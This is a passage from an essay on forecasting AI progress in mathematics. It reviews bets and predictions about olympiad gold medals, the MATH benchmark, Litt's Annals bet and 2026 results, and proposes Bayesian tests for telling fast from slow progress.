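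The bet is weak evidence about takeoff because it only concerned when an AI would win a gold medal. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would be taking a risk too, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". The medal came earlier than Christiano expected, but ability could still have risen gradually to that level.

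Greg Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the new models had mainly become more reliable, because they got all five proofs right with a single submission each. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, rated the five problems that the models solved at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or less. Two months before the IMO, Google had announced that a model had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. A result that forecasters gave an 8% or 16% chance can therefore be a small step beyond what AI could already do. Whether a gain counts as a Jump depends on the earlier trend, not on how much it surprised people.

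One reader of Christiano's post, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, had anticipated something like this, noting that a specialised program might have scored 35 on the 2015 problems without coming close to solving the sixth.

### How wording decides a forecast

Before the contest, Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that there was a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution. Language models solved five, including problem 3. Problem 3 is usually hard, but in 2025 it was of medium difficulty. A comment on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) notes that even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, sometimes solved it.

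The event Burnham had considered very unlikely happened, but without the ability he had in mind. He had warned beforehand that medals were a fickle measure and that creativity was what mattered, so calling the contest uninformative was not just an excuse. Still, if he had named a difficulty rating instead of a problem number, nobody would have had to judge whether his explanation was fair.

The wording of a question also mattered to people who bet money on it. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records trades that priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar in a market that ended in December 2025. The rules required an AI to win either the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate prize contest, and companies' announced gold scores apparently did not count. Yudkowsky had noticed this problem in 2021. The Grand Challenge seemed to require developers to publish their system before the contest, so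 he forecast that the technical ability would exist, whether or not anyone met that condition.

Even Christiano and Yudkowsky had not agreed on an exact deadline. Yudkowsky wrote of the ability "existing by end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would probably have gone up to 10% with the later deadline. The July results made the difference irrelevant, but if the success had come in November, the two would have disputed what they had predicted.

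### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a collection of school contest problems with short answers. The best score at the time was about 7%. His forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022 and about 50% by mid-2025. A Google model reached 50% in mid-2022.

Steinhardt also asked Alexander Wei, one of his doctoral students, for a forecast. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Wei's recollection that he predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. That month, he announced a gold-medal score for a model his team had built at OpenAI.

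Progress on MATH was much faster than forecasters predicted, but it is hard to say whether this was a Jump. The benchmark was only a few months old when they made their forecasts, so there was hardly any earlier trend to extend.

Christiano has suggested that people who know a subject well make such errors because they tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field. He had been at the Olympiad in 2008, and at first thought gold in 2025 was out of the question. Within a week he had looked at real problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate a lot, although AI had made no progress in that time. He added that Yudkowsky had picked the Christiano prediction he disagreed with most, so losing on it would make Christiano's other views look worse than they were. But Christiano did not think either point was the main explanation. He said that public progress in mathematics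 over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

### Litt's bet

Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, that AI would not be writing papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* by early 2030, by the standards at the time of the bet. Litt gave 3 to 1 odds, so he breaks even on average if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding.

In January 2026 Litt explained the other terms to Epoch AI. The AI system has to work on its own, at a marginal cost of about $100,000 a paper, a rough estimate of what such a paper costs from a human mathematician. It also has to succeed regularly. One strange counterexample to a major conjecture would not be enough, although he allowed that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis probably would be.

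Several results from 2026 meet some of these terms. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was good enough for the *Annals* in Timothy Gowers's opinion, but it was a single counterexample. The AI system needed an expert's guidance for the Riemann proof. The 722 manuscripts of October come closest to meeting all the terms, because one model wrote nearly all of them from simple prompts with modest computing. If specialists conclude that several are correct and important enough, Besiroglu should win about three years before the deadline. The two men might first have to decide whether "publishable" covers the quality of the writing, which some mathematicians have found very poor.

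Litt intended the bet as a proxy for whether AI would have an absolute advantage over people in mathematical research, but by January 2026 he considered it a very poor one. Some mathematicians write an *Annals* paper every year, while he had written one in his career, so by the terms of the bet they are far more productive than he is. Yet he does not think they have an absolute advantage over him, because he approaches mathematics differently and is better at proving interesting theorems in some areas. An AI system that wrote excellent papers could likewise be like one more very strong mathematician, with its own strengths and weaknesses.

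Besiroglu could therefore win in a Slow world, for example if AI wrote 50 *Annals* papers a year, all in combinatorics and analysis, while algebraic geometers remained far ahead of it. Litt could also win shortly before a Fast world arrived, if AI overtook the experts in 2031. A better proxy would require papers in, say, ten named subfields, and would require some of those papers to introduce a new theory.

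### Litt's other predictions

In the same interview, Litt predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium problems autonomously in the next ten years, and he expected at most one solution from anyone. He gave the Riemann Hypothesis about a 15% chance, higher than he otherwise might have, because André Weil's proof of a similar statement suggests roughly what a proof should look like.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution eight months later. If the solution is correct and the company's account of it is accurate, Litt's prediction failed more than nine years before its deadline. If OpenAI's agents used ideas from Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, as they alleged, the system did not work alone and the prediction still stands. The Riemann proof doesn't refute the prediction either, since Alpöge set the direction. But Litt had also said that the tasks AI could help with did not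 seem to be the main obstacles to resolving major conjectures, and the Riemann proof is strong evidence against that.

When the First Proof organisers posted their ten lemmas in February, Litt guessed that AI would solve two or three. He was right about publicly available systems, which solved three, but OpenAI's and Google's internal systems brought the total to between six and eight. Traders on Manifold may have made the same mistake about the 2025 Olympiad, since they knew what public models could do but not what systems the companies were about to enter. On 12 July, a few days before the Olympiad, they put the chance of an AI winning gold at 45%, well below the market's earlier peak.

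Litt's more modest predictions did better. He had said that within a year AI might resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones stated in print that someone had ideally thought about for at least a few hours. AI did this easily in 2026.

Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, got closer by extending trends in computing power and other measures. In a 2025 podcast, they discussed what AI might do by the end of the decade. One said that AI would most likely do the bulk of the work on a famous problem in mathematics or physics, after smart people had pointed it in the right direction. The other, who said they were not a mathematician, would not find an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within five years very surprising. This is close to what happened in November 2026, years before their deadline.

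One success doesn't show that extending trends is reliable. But Litt lowered his estimate because he thought a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would need objects and theories that did not yet exist. Sevilla and Edelman extended trends, so their forecast did not depend on what a proof would require.

Where these forecasts were wrong, AI nearly always did more than people expected or did it sooner. The errors are not independent, because the arrival of reasoning models explains several of them. They also all concern problems that somebody had already stated, so it would be risky to assume that forecasts about theory building are too cautious by the same amount.

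### Forecasts that are still open

In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem* gave AI a 56% chance of solving a problem graded "breakthrough", the highest grade in FrontierMath: Open Problems, by the end of 2027. The market was small and the estimate predates all the famous results of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what informed people think now.

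The market could also still resolve to "No". The Riemann proof does not count because the collection includes only problems whose answers an ordinary program can check. AI must also solve a problem before any human does. A "No" might therefore mean that the collection had no suitable breakthrough problem, rather than that AI was too weak to solve one.

In his longer forecast, from January 2026, Litt predicted that automated systems would very likely have advantages over people in many areas of mathematics within 15 or 20 years. He said he based this mainly on "vibes", and joked that in AI forecasting anything beyond five years can mean never. He has since shortened his timelines. Jacob Tsimerman has forecast that AI will do mathematics better than mathematicians by July 2028.

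### How far an observation should move a belief

Even a forecast with a clear outcome may not help to tell a Fast world from a Slow one. An observation does so only if it is more likely in one of them. The rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance in a Fast world ÷ chance in a Slow world)

Suppose someone thinks a Fast world and a Slow world are equally likely. She puts the chance that mathematicians will be widely using an AI-invented definition by 2028 at 60% in a Fast world and 20% in a Slow one. If this happens, her odds of a Fast world rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or from 50% to 75%.

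She also expects the price of an AI-proved lemma to halve by 2028, with a probability of 0.9 in a Fast world and 0.8 in a Slow one. Cheaper lemmas would be real progress, but because she expects them in either world, they would raise the odds of a Fast world to only 1.125 to 1, or 53%.

She would learn more if the price did not halve. The chance of that is 0.1 in a Fast world and 0.2 in a Slow one, so her probability of a Fast world would fall to 33%. Events that almost everybody expects are therefore worth watching mainly in case they fail to happen. Her probability would fall by the same amount if mathematicians did not adopt an AI definition, because the chance of that is 0.4 in a Fast world and 0.8 in a Slow one, which is the same ratio.

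An event that is very unlikely in both worlds can still be informative. Suppose that in January 2026 someone thought Fast and Slow worlds were equally likely, and put the chance of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that year at 5% in a Fast world and 1% in a Slow one. A proof would have raised his probability of a Fast world from 50% to 83%. Someone else, also starting at 50%, might picture a Slow world as one in which AI can prove almost anything that people state precisely, but people still build the theories. If she put the chances at 5% and 4%, the same proof would have raised her probability only to 56%. Both would have updated correctly, but they disagree about what a Slow world would look like, and more theorems of the same kind will not settle that disagreement.

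Multiplying the ratios of several observations combines them correctly only if the observations are independent within each world. Two independent observations with a ratio of 3 each would raise a probability of 50% to 90%. If both come from the same new model, seeing one may make the other almost certain, and the probability should then rise only to close to 75%. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on FrontierMath, First Proof and the November test of formal proofs should count as between one and three observations.

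### Observations worth waiting for

The observations in this table should discriminate better than another famous theorem, provided that someone measures them carefully:

| Observation | In a Fast world | In a Slow world | What could mislead | Measured by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between AI passing specialists in one subfield and in the next | Months | Years, with some subfields holding out | People try AI on some subfields first | Partly, from famous results only |
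| Fixed-budget results on preregistered problems | Rise quickly, even as the problems get harder | Rise, then stall where problems need new concepts | Few problems, and changes in grading | Yes, but with too few rounds for a trend |
| Work with objects invented after training | Soon as good as work with familiar objects | Much worse for years | A new object may be an old one under another name | No |
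| Definitions that other mathematicians adopt | Common within a few years | Rare | People may supply the idea, or fail to understand a good one | No |
| Cost per accepted result | Falls for harder and harder results | Falls for lemmas, stays high for new theory | Published costs may omit failures and checking | For First Proof lemmas, computing only |
| Share of a sweep that succeeds | Rises with each model, even on leftover problems | Drops once the easier problems are gone | Companies choose the list and the number of attempts | Roughly, for one sweep |

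### Subfields and preregistered problems

AI's famous results between May and November 2026 were spread across five subfields. This looks like the short delay expected in a Fast world, but a single result doesn't show that AI is better than the specialists in a subfield.

A better test would set perhaps 20 unpublished lemmas in each of ten subfields and record when AI first beat a panel of specialists in each subfield. This would be a huge amount of work. The second round of First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 solutions, and at that rate one system's 200 solutions would need more than 150 referees. The organisers would also have to repeat the test for every generation of models. Requiring proofs in Lean would leave referees with much less to do, but people would still have to write or check 200 formal statements.

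The organisers could also ask specialists to say beforehand how hard each problem is. Litt recommends this for open problems, because mathematicians tend to call a problem easy once AI has solved it. He also suggests asking whether the same proof would be exciting if a human had written it.

Fixed-budget tests are the best way to detect a Jump. First Proof has changed its problems and grading between rounds, but its organisers could get a trend from a single round by running old models on the new problems. Suppose the best current model solves 45%. If the best model from six months earlier solves 25% and the best from a year earlier solves 10%, progress has been fairly steady. If the older models instead solve 12% and 10%, most of the gain came in the last six months. The old models would have to work without web search if any solutions had been published since their release. The test is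 possible only while companies keep those models available.

### New objects and definitions

Litt doubted in January that models could learn to work with an object invented after their training, such as Peter Scholze's Gestalten. Nobody has tested this directly, but First Proof's methods would suit such a test. The organisers could ask people working on a new theory for lemmas they have proved but not published, along with lemmas of similar length about older objects. Each system would get the papers that define the new object.

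The comparison would also need a human baseline, because the early lemmas of a young theory may be easy. Suppose AI solves 14 of 20 lemmas about old objects and six of 20 about new ones, while graduate students given the same papers and a few weeks solve ten of each. The new lemmas would then be no harder in themselves, and AI's lower score on them would probably reflect difficulty with unfamiliar objects. In a Fast world, the gap between AI's two scores should close within a few model generations. This result would be more informative than an equally large gain on familiar material, because many people who expect a Slow world also expect AI to keep improving on familiar material.

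Litt listed several things that would impress him: giving an interesting new definition, asking a good question, conjecturing a new phenomenon, developing a theory, and inventing a technique for which he could find no precursor in the literature. To decide whether a proof contains a really new idea, he suggested waiting five years and counting the new results proved with it. The solution of the finite field Kakeya conjecture would pass this test easily because it introduced the polynomial method, which has been very influential. AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 at the 2024 Olympiad would fail because it was essentially a long case-by-case analysis.

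Five years is too long to wait for anyone choosing a career now. An idea from the October manuscripts would be judged in 2031, after the deadlines for both Litt's bet and Tsimerman's forecast. A quicker test would be to show specialists a mix of definitions written by AI and by people, without revealing who wrote them, and ask which they would use in their own work. Counting citations would be less reliable, because AI systems that write hundreds of papers could cite one another's definitions even if no mathematician found them useful.

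A Fast world could also be mistaken for a Slow one. AI might develop concepts that work very well for AI but that hardly any person understands. Mathematicians would then adopt few of its definitions, as they would in a Slow world. Wide adoption would therefore be strong evidence of theory building, but low adoption would be much weaker evidence against it.

### Costs and success rates

The computing cost of an accepted First Proof solution fell from about $23 in June to $5 in October for OpenAI's models. By itself, this drop does little to decide between forecasts of fast and slow progress, since almost everyone expects computing to get cheaper. The figures also leave out checking, which accounts for most of the real cost. If two referees each spent a day on every one of Astra's ten solutions, at $500 a day, checking would cost $10,000, or more than $1,400 for each of the seven that were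 correct. Cutting the computing cost from $5 to $1 would not noticeably change the total cost per correct solution.

Tracking the full cost of different kinds of results, including failures and checking, would be more useful. In a Slow world, the cost of a lemma could fall to almost nothing while AI still couldn't produce a good new theory at any price. In a Fast world, both costs should fall. The $100,000 in Litt's bet could be a reference point for the harder results, since a human paper of the highest standard costs roughly that much.

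Success rates are even harder to interpret when the list of problems changes. Litt recalled that in one OpenAI paper, researchers had looked at about ten problems from conference proceedings and solved one. OpenAI's October sweep solved about 9% of roughly 4,000 problems. The rates are almost the same, but AI had improved in the meantime, and the lists had little in common.

The most informative next step would be to run later models on the problems that the October model failed to solve, of which there should be about 3,600. If a new model with the same budget solved 30, less than 1%, the October model had probably already solved most of the problems that suit systems of this kind. If it solved 900, or 25%, AI would be getting better at problems that had recently been too hard for it, which is much more likely in a Fast world. OpenAI could run this test on each new model, but outsiders can't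 until it publishes the unsolved problems.
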